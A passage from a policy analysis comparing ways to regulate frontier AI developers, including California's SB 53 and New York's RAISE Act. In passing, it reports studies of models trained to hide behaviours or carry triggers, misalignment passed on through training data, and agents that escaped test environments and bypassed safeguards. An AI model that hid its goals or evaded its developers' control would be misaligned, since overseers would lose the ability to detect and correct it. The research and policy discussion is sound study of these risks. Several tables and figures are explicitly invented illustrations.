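Medicines regulators mostly approve one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this works because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes riskier after its release. A safe bank product, however, can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. US regulators therefore set many of their requirements for the whole institution, and larger institutions often face different ones.

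"Frontier" companies, which develop the most advanced AI, resemble banks in this respect. They change their products constantly, and customers depend on what they do after the sale. If the laboratory in the hospital case cut the team that watches for attacks on its model, every product built on the model would become less safe, even though the model itself had not changed.

The comparison with banks slightly overstates the case for supervision. Supervisors can compare a bank's capital with its loans, but no equally well-established measure exists for an AI company. Many closely supervised banks also failed or needed rescuing in 2008.

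### Risks that belong to no single model

A developer might discover a training method that makes models far more powerful but guard it badly, and a foreign government could then steal the method and train its own model. Rules about the developer's models wouldn't prevent this, because the government wouldn't need those models. A legislature could try to regulate dangerous methods directly, but the statute would have to describe them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the description might reveal the secret.

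Sabotage by staff is a similar problem. A company that doesn't vet new employees properly might hire someone who disables its internal safety systems. The company might also quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to guard against sabotage.

Internal use is hard to address with a model-based rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that never sells its best model and instead uses it to make money on the financial markets. The danger depends partly on the model, but also on the trading strategies, staff and other software that the company combines with it.

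Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a very capable agent that doesn't know how to make biological weapons might be combined with a much weaker model that has some of that knowledge. A company might also run 200 small models as a team, each trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. None of them would come near a threshold of 10^26, however capable the team was.

These are mostly thought experiments, but there is now some evidence on internal use. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, describes AI agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, also takes such escapes seriously and thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks. A rule that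 applied only when a company released a model would apply too late to prevent an escape during testing.

### A trigger in dollars

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute. It would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on broad data, with the aim of matching or exceeding people on a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the two tests.

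They expect such a trigger to need less updating than one based on models, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the technology. Legislators with no technical training can also follow it more easily. The estimate could still be contentious. A company that uses the same data centres for AI research and for its cloud customers would have to divide the costs between them, and would have a reason to assign as much as possible to the customers.

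Attaching obligations to the company makes some duties simpler, because nobody has to decide where one model ends and the next begins. A model-based rule might require a safety report for every new model, and companies would then have to decide whether a fine-tuned version, or the same model with new tools, counted as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions between those dates.

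They leave open how strict the duties should be, partly because they may disagree about it. The lightest version would require companies to publish information about their riskiest activities. A middle version might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for a company's most dangerous decisions. The strictest version would resemble the supervision of nuclear power stations, with licences for each site, constant inspections and security clearance for staff.

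The proposal doesn't cover narrow systems, such as software that only processes insurance claims or recognises faces. It wouldn't have covered the triage product if that product had used a small model that could only rank patients. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds and broad use-based bills, but they accept that some rules on uses may be justified and that a statute might combine approaches. Banks, for example, have to obey both consumer protection law and their supervisors.

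### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the Carnegie paper came out. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It mixes model-based and company-based regulation. A company is covered because of the model it builds, and the heavier duties also depend on its revenue, but many of the duties concern the company's procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of design as a possible intermediate step towards their own.

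AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Legislators originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they raised it to address opponents' concerns and also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

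The invented companies below show how much the choice of trigger matters.

| Company | Yearly spending on covered research | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Covered by the $1 billion trigger? | Status under SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established laboratory | $5 billion | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| New laboratory with rich investors | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Yes | Frontier developer, with lighter duties |
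| Laboratory that trains very efficiently | $1.2 billion | 6 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Yes | None |
| Small company that distils other models | $80 million | 5 × 10^24 | $30 million | No | None |

A new laboratory might have one of the most powerful models in the world, but California excuses it from the heavier duties because it has hardly any customers yet and therefore little revenue. Research spending is a better guide than revenue to what such a company can build.

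Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and its own staff, and makes sure its staff follow the framework.

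The framework also has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. SB 53 therefore deals with two of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main worries, internal use and disloyal staff. It does less about stolen methods, because the cybersecurity clause mentions only model weights.

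The legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
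- evaded the control of its developer or user

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which is a typical company-based duty because it doesn't depend on any model's properties. A frontier developer may not punish an employee who reports a violation of the statute or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

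Only the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its annual revenue.

The bigger weakness is that each company writes its own framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks but sets no minimum level of safety that the frameworks must meet. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. The company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The group also says that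 each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years.

Making companies keep promises they wrote themselves still has some value. Before SB 53, a developer could ignore its framework without breaking any AI law. Now it has to change the framework publicly before departing from it, which gives journalists, rivals and employees a chance to object.

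### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. She then negotiated amendments and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended Act uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and requires much the same frameworks and reports, though the two laws still differ in several ways.

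| Matter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that it happened |
| Registration | None | Large developers register and disclose major owners |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on critical risks | No provision |
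| Changing the rules | A state department recommends changes to the definitions | A new office can add reporting duties by regulation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York comes closer to treating AI developers like banks. The legislature put the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the department's costs. A privately held company's statement must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. This duty concerns the company and would be the same whatever its models could do.

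But New York gave up other company-based measures in the negotiations. The final Act leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Whistleblowers would be especially useful to an office that learns about a company mainly from the company's own reports.

New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Hochul also said that the state might require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*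 (2026). The unit had a leader but was still hiring other staff, so it isn't yet clear how closely it will be able to check what companies file.

Other states are moving the same way. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three that have enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks.

### The G7's code for developers

The G7 governments had already addressed companies directly in October 2023, when they published the non-binding *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* alongside the eleven principles that Japan later reproduced for businesses. Unlike the OECD's recommendation, the code addresses only organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and it lists eleven actions for them.

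Some of the actions the code recommends concern particular systems, such as testing them before release and publishing their capabilities and limits. Others could also apply to a bank, such as adopting and disclosing policies on governance and risk management, sharing information about incidents, and investing in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats. The code suggests protecting algorithms as well as model weights, so it goes further on the theft of methods than SB 53 did two years later.

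The code is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI, but it sets no threshold for compute, spending or revenue. Each company decides for itself whether its systems are that advanced. This vagueness does little harm in a voluntary code, whose signatories can now file reports on what they do, but a statute with the same wording would leave small companies unable to tell whether it applied to them.

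### Proposals from late 2026

Members of the US Congress have made several proposals, none of which is law, that combine duties on companies with powers over their models. According to Hashim and colleagues, who also covered the stricter MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the SAFE AI Act would override stronger state laws, so New York's 72-hour deadline could remain in force under either.

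In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on their premises, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposes that a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This duty would cover internal use, so it would apply even if the laboratory had no plan to sell the model during that time.

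The UK government sought powers over AI companies through cybersecurity legislation. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) on 12 October that the government couldn't leave it entirely to AI companies to judge and control the dangers of their own products. He said the government would consider amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect essential services. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow.

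Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly. According to her article for the news site UnHerd, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Both accounts could be right, since Telecompaper summarises the amendment's purpose and Smith describes its possible reach. How far the powers extend in practice will depend heavily on the secondary legislation.

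The table breaks one or two clauses from each proposal into trigger, duty-holder and content. The UK row follows Smith's account.

| Clause | Trigger | Duty-holder | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, blocking power | The government considers a model dangerous | The model's developer | Obey an order that blocks it |
| SAFE AI Act, evaluators | A company develops frontier AI | That company | Let government evaluators work inside it |
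| SAFE AI Act, liability | A model takes an unintended action against a third party | The model's developer | Bear legal liability |
| Amodei's plan, waiting period | A much stronger model could help build the next one | The frontier laboratory | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| UK clause | An essential service relies on a model | The model's developer, wherever it is | Accept inspection and test the model |

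The UK clause applies to a foreign company because of a use of AI, but the duty it imposes concerns the company's models. Calling it just use-based, model-based or company-based would leave out most of what it does.

Smith objects that Parliament probably had only one day to debate such broad powers, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. Those delays harm a country that needs the newest models to find security flaws. But a British law on frontier AI can't have caused the 7 percent, because Britain didn't have one.

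In a report published on 18 November, a month after the government tabled its amendment, MPs on the business committee still listed gaps in British law on access to models, internal deployment, incident reporting and the power to stop a dangerous system.

### Evasion and entrenchment

A company might split itself up to avoid a spending threshold. Five subsidiaries that each spent $300 million would stay below a $1 billion threshold, despite spending $1.5 billion together. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. In banking law, for example, they look at who controls a group of companies. SB 53 similarly adds affiliates' revenue together. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so an attempt to split one would also be hard to hide.

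Howard and Perault's worry about legal costs that only large firms can afford applies here too. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 1 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 10 percent of a $100 million one. A company-based trigger addresses this worry better than most rules do, because the company with the smaller budget pays nothing. Incumbents could still gain a subtler advantage. Under SB 53, companies must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest companies will have the most influence over that consensus. A growing rival would then have to adopt procedures designed for somebody else's business.

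### Small but capable developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry most about a problem created by the exemption for small firms. Suppose the cost of building a model with a given ability halves every year. A model that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $62.5 million in four years, so a company far below the threshold could build it. If today's best models could help someone make a biological weapon, the law would by then not cover most of the danger.

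Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the frontier would still need its own rules, because the strongest models would have risks that cheaper ones lacked. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. If only a few smaller firms had the dangerous capability, a second company-based law might cover them. Once many had it, governments could restrict who may possess powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They have more confidence in spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using the best AI.

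California's legislators conceded much the same in SB 53. They found that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation "may be needed at that time". This is a reasonable way to begin, but it relies on somebody noticing those risks early enough. The state's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and recommend updates, which should help.

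### Regulatory capture

A regulator with fewer than ten companies to supervise will get to know them well and may come to share their view of what is reasonable. Economists call this regulatory capture. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. A chief executive who asks for rules could have his company's interests in mind, but the plan would also let a government stop Anthropic's own training, which is hard to explain by commercial advantage alone.

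The objection is harder to answer for self-regulation, which the US executive branch is considering. Under this model, the industry helps to run a body that writes legally binding rules under the supervision of a government agency. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, is the usual example. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, acknowledges that critics expect either regulatory capture or stifling regulation, but argues that careful design can limit both. The rules would bind all frontier developers, and a company could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

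Those checks would do more against harsh rules than against weak ones, because companies don't appeal rules that are too easy. The number of members also matters. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can dominate it. In a body with seven members, two or three companies might be able to block anything they disliked.

Another answer is to put supervisors inside the companies and give them enforcement powers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a proposal that supervisors should be able to prohibit, delay, change or undo the deployment of a frontier model. Unless supervisors can threaten companies with punishment, it argues, they could see a catastrophe coming and be unable to stop it. Supervisors who spend years in one company may also grow sympathetic to it, which is why bank regulators often rotate their examiners.

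### The laboratory in the hospital case

If the laboratory spends $1.2 billion a year on covered research and earns $2 billion, Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it whatever the size of its models. California's SB 53 would not cover it if its largest model is the one with 120 billion parameters, because training that model took about a ninth of the compute needed to meet the law's threshold.

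A larger model wouldn't have changed much for the woman who waited four hours. Her case involved one patient, and misreading a description isn't on California's list of conduct. If the same weakness injured 60 patients in different hospitals, the laboratory could argue that these were 60 separate incidents, none of them close to the threshold. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, she might try to hold the laboratory liable for an unintended action, but its lawyers would say that the model only produced text, and the firm and the hospital acted on it.

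The British clause might apply to the laboratory if the hospital belonged to the National Health Service, since British cyber rules treat NHS trusts as operators of essential services. But the bill is about cybersecurity, and nobody had attacked the triage product.

A legislature could use the same trigger to impose more useful duties. It could require every large developer to keep a register of faults that customers report, warn all its customers about the serious ones and give notice before changing a model they rely on. If ten medical software firms had each complained about the model's handling of rare symptoms, the laboratory would then have had to connect the complaints and tell the triage firm. It couldn't avoid this duty by arguing that the weakness wasn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, as it could under the EU's chapter on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their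 proposal for more extreme dangers, but bank supervision ordinarily includes a duty to handle complaints properly.

The software firm and the hospital each spend far less than $1 billion a year on AI research. A law that applied only above that level of spending would not stop the firm from training its product on city records alone, or the hospital from letting nurses skip the check.

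## Where the risk arises and who is able to control it

The four views rest partly on different factual beliefs about where danger arises. If a danger enters a model during training, it makes sense to give duties to the laboratory. If it appears only when a tired nurse relies on a ranked list, the laboratory can do little about it. Research from 2026 has found clear examples of both kinds of danger.

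### Flaws that enter during training

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider use-based rules particularly ill-suited to deception by AI. A tendency to deceive develops in training, and users, who may be the ones deceived, can rarely detect it. Rules on how a bank's customers use AI would be little help if the AI itself were defrauding those customers.

Even specialist methods often fail to find such flaws. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 language models for testing those methods. Researchers trained each model to have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to not admit it when asked. They then gave an AI investigator different sets of tools. It did best with tools that used other models to write many varied prompts for the model being tested. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour, and extra training against admitting it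 made it harder to find. Researchers planted these flaws deliberately, so accidental ones could be easier or harder to detect. Either way, a nurse who sees only a ranked list has no realistic chance of detecting them.

A flaw can also pass between models through data that look harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) started with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that had become hostile and harmful after training on insecure code. They had it write sequences of numbers, removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The copy gave hostile or harmful answers to neutral questions about 10 percent of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. Training on the hostile model's worked solutions to school maths problems had a similar effect, even after strict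 filtering.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started out different. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two networks start out identical, a small step of training the second to imitate the first never moves it away from what the first has learned, whatever data is used. A company therefore can't rule out this kind of flaw by reading its training data. It needs to know which model generated the data, and usually only the developer has that record.

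Flaws can also enter when somebody adapts a finished model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. On a chosen set of questions, it misbehaved in 20 percent of its answers, while the original model never did. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50 percent. The wider misbehaviour didn't appear when the training examples included a user asking for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Other researchers produced the wider misbehaviour by training on bad medical advice.

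In the hospital case, the software firm fine-tunes the model. If its triage records included many bad decisions, the laboratory's tests of the original model might not reveal what the firm's training had done. It isn't certain that ordinary hospital records would have this effect, because most of the experiments used data written at least partly by AI. Betley and colleagues also made models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so a firm that tested its product without the trigger would find nothing wrong.

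### Errors that appear only in use

A model that performs well alone can also perform badly when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

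Given the full written scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, which was worse than the control group. They were no better than the control group at deciding whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, so accuracy had already fallen by some 26 percentage points because the conversations gave the models less information than the written scenarios did. It fell by at least another 34 points because people didn't pick the right condition from the models' suggestions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. In one extreme case, two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but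 one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests that didn't involve people failed to predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of their users got the matching scenario right. Simulated patients also did better than real ones. The laboratory in the hospital case had tested its model on a few exam questions, which would have been almost useless for predicting how the model would perform on a busy night.

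The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. That would help with the missing information, but people would still have to recognise a good answer. Experts can struggle with this too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse either way than the AI alone.

A trial that varied both the model and the setting could show which contributes more to a given error. Here are some invented results, in urgent patients ranked too low per 1,000:

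| Model | City hospital, rankings checked | Rural hospital, rankings unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4 | 20 |
| Improved | 3 | 18 |

If improving the model prevents one or two errors while the change of setting adds at least 15, the hospital's duties would matter most. If the pattern is reversed, the laboratory's duties would matter most. A real trial should also separate the effect of a rural hospital from the effect of skipping the checks. Such a trial could easily miss a hidden flaw that needs a rare trigger. For flaws of that kind, the best evidence would be that auditors reliably find planted ones before a model is released.

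The laboratory could look for hidden behaviour once per model, the firm could repeat those tests after fine-tuning, and the hospital could try the product with its own nurses. Each would test something different, so there would be little duplication. But the EU's rules have a gap at the fine-tuning stage. A company that fine-tunes a model into a coding assistant usually uses too little compute to count as the model's provider, and a coding assistant isn't normally a high-risk system, so nobody would have to check for the problem that Betley's team found. Requiring companies to rerun the original developer's safety tests after fine-tuning would fill the gap fairly cheaply.

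### Whether a compute threshold can last

In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released its first o1 models, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many larger models at maths and coding, though its training almost certainly used less compute than the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

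These models also made training compute harder to define. Developers used to spend about 1 percent of this compute on the later stages of training, but industry observers put the figure for the new models at 10 to 20 percent. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear whether all the computing it does should count. If a company's largest model produces a better design for a small one, a legislature would have to decide whether the duties attached to the large model should also apply to the small one.

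The best statistical evidence on compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. If y is the share of questions a model gets right, their equation is roughly

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + model

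The last three terms measure progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and what is specific to one model. Using ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the right-hand side, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that got half the questions right would then get about 69 percent right.

At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the beginning. Below the frontier, compute predicted performance much less well. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. Even after allowing for developer and release date, the most efficient tenth of models got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth.

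A compute threshold identifies the most advanced models of the day well, but it can miss other models that have a particular dangerous ability. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed for it then falls 50-fold. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, could then have it. Falling costs weaken a spending threshold in the same way. The 50-fold fall is only a rough guide, since Mertens and colleagues measured it on one test and at a low score.

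### Capability from outside the model

Their calculation also leaves out the computing a model does when somebody uses it. Goemans and colleagues distinguish three kinds of "non-model gain":

- Inference gain comes from more computing at the time of use, for example by producing many answers and combining them. One such technique let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models, including o3-mini.
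- Systems gain comes from tools, instructions and teams of agents around the model. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system for cyber espionage around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.
- Asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data on software flaws or dangerous pathogens.

Even with 40 trillion tokens of training text, the small Qwen model would have needed only 6 × 4 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's legal threshold. Systems gains are also easy to copy, because anyone can reuse a published design.

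One objection is that the underlying model still limits what tools can add. Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding system, for example, needed a model at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability with tools and extra computing power. Because nobody can find the absolute limit of what a model can do, they suggest that developers test what an attacker could get out of it with a given budget and amount of time.

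Rules on the computing done when a model is used would be difficult to enforce. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging approach do not cover this computing. He then rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it. The technology for 15 is already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a hostile government running its own models. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but insufficient alone.

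Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes some who support them, some who reject them and some who would combine them with other measures. Compute is easy to measure but may predict risk poorly, while data on how people use a model predict risk better but are hard to get.

Repeated testing would help show whether a threshold identifies the dangerous models. For example, researchers might test 200 new models and find dangerous abilities in 20. If a threshold covers 25 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones, it misses five and needlessly covers ten harmless ones. If the same threshold misses 12 of 20 dangerous models the next year, it needs replacing.

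A legislature could also use two triggers in sequence. Compute or research spending would determine which companies have to test their models, and the results would determine what else those companies have to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if dangerous abilities were the only trigger, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Using two triggers avoids this problem. A company above several thresholds could send every regulator the same results. Small models would still escape the testing requirement, so a regulator should test a few that do surprisingly well on public benchmarks.

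### The Texas job advertisement

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that use-based rules can cost more than rules on models or companies, because far more organisations have to follow them. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management policies and yearly impact assessments for AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and healthcare.

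In one hypothetical example, a small business advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, which affects people's access to work, so the business might plausibly need an impact assessment for using social media. The same could be true if it used a language model to draft the job description.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as filed in the Texas Legislature, doesn't fully support this. It exempted small businesses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan mention elsewhere in their paper. It also covered an AI system only if the system was likely to change the outcome of a decision and weighed "more heavily than any other factor". A draft job description would rarely meet that test. A large employer advertising on a platform would have more reason to worry, since the platform's algorithm is probably the main factor in who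 sees the advertisement. Even then, the bill left unclear whether the duty fell on the employer or on the platform, which runs the algorithm.

The same test would have had an odd result in the hospital case. The triage product was plainly covered on busy nights, when its ranked list outweighed everything else, but the hospital could have argued that the same product was exempt on quiet days, when a nurse's judgement might have outweighed the list.

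Where the assessment applied, it had to cover the system's purpose, data, known limits, monitoring and risk of unlawful discrimination. Comparing the product's errors for men and women might well have exposed its weakness. But a small private hospital could have been exempt from the assessment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe burdens but don't estimate their total. In an invented example, 20,000 businesses spending $5,000 each would pay $100 million a year, the same total as ten laboratories spending $10 million each. The laboratories could spread the cost over millions of customers, while a business such as a clinic would have to take the $5,000 out of its own budget. But the laboratories' spending wouldn't cover checks on whether the clinic's nurses use the product properly.

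Requiring assessments also prevents some beneficial uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic benefits of general-purpose technologies come largely from their spread through the economy. If every new use needs an assessment, senior managers will make the decisions and their staff will experiment less.

The Texas Legislature passed a different law, *H.B. No. 149*, which applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026), it bans specified uses and sets up a programme for trying out new products. The paper also reports that Colorado passed a law like HB 1709 in 2024 but delayed it. A court then blocked the law after a developer sued, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement without the impact assessments. Both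 states still regulate uses, so they seem to have objected mainly to the paperwork.

Nobody can measure what Colorado's original duties would have cost, because they never took effect. The EU's high-risk rules should provide better evidence after December 2027. Researchers could then compare what firms and hospitals spend on compliance with the number of faults they find, and check whether similar organisations outside the EU adopt AI faster.

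Duplicate paperwork is the easier problem to fix. Under HB 1709, an assessment written for another law would have counted if it was reasonably similar, and one assessment could have covered several comparable systems. The bill would also have required developers to give deployers, such as hospitals, the information they needed so that they wouldn't have to investigate the model themselves.

### The case for regulating functions

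*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) defends rules based on what AI does and its consequences. Software that only screens tenants or scores loans has a known task, so a regulator can compare its answers with correct ones. A general-purpose model may write children's stories in one product and legal documents in another, and the dangers have little in common. A rule for the model has to ignore most of what makes each use dangerous and rely on technical features such as size and compute, which are poor indicators of most harms.

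Rules based on technical definitions miss some dangers and cover some harmless work. A compute threshold could exclude a low-compute bot that spreads misinformation and include a large climate model. Companies also design products to fall outside the definitions. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, and some seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the law covered.

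They accept technical triggers as a last resort if three conditions hold: rules on use can't practically deal with the risk, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits exceed the costs. Catastrophic harm, such as a pandemic started with AI's help, could meet these conditions. Even then, they want regulators to look beyond AI, because someone who gets a dangerous design from a model still needs biological materials and a laboratory. Governments can therefore screen orders for materials and license the researchers who handle them.

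This position is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's than the labels suggest. Both papers allow special rules for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal excludes narrow software. A legislature could adopt function-based rules for triage and hiring and company-based rules for the largest developers without contradicting itself.

Wang and colleagues observe that once several companies have modified a general-purpose model, a court may be unable to separate their contributions. Alongside function-based rules for the hospital and the firm, the laboratory would therefore still need a duty to share its test results with them and answer their questions, even if it had no direct duty to the patient.

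### What six regimes leave out

All of these approaches can miss AI that acts without a human decision. In their October 2026 book, Darapaneni and colleagues divide an AI system into eight layers and score how far six sets of rules cover each one. A score of 0 means that no provision covers the layer, 1 that a provision covers it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance, 2 that general duties apply, and 3 that specific, enforceable duties apply. "Retrieval" is the information a system looks up, the "agent" layer is the part that plans and delegates tasks, and "feedback" is results that return as new data.

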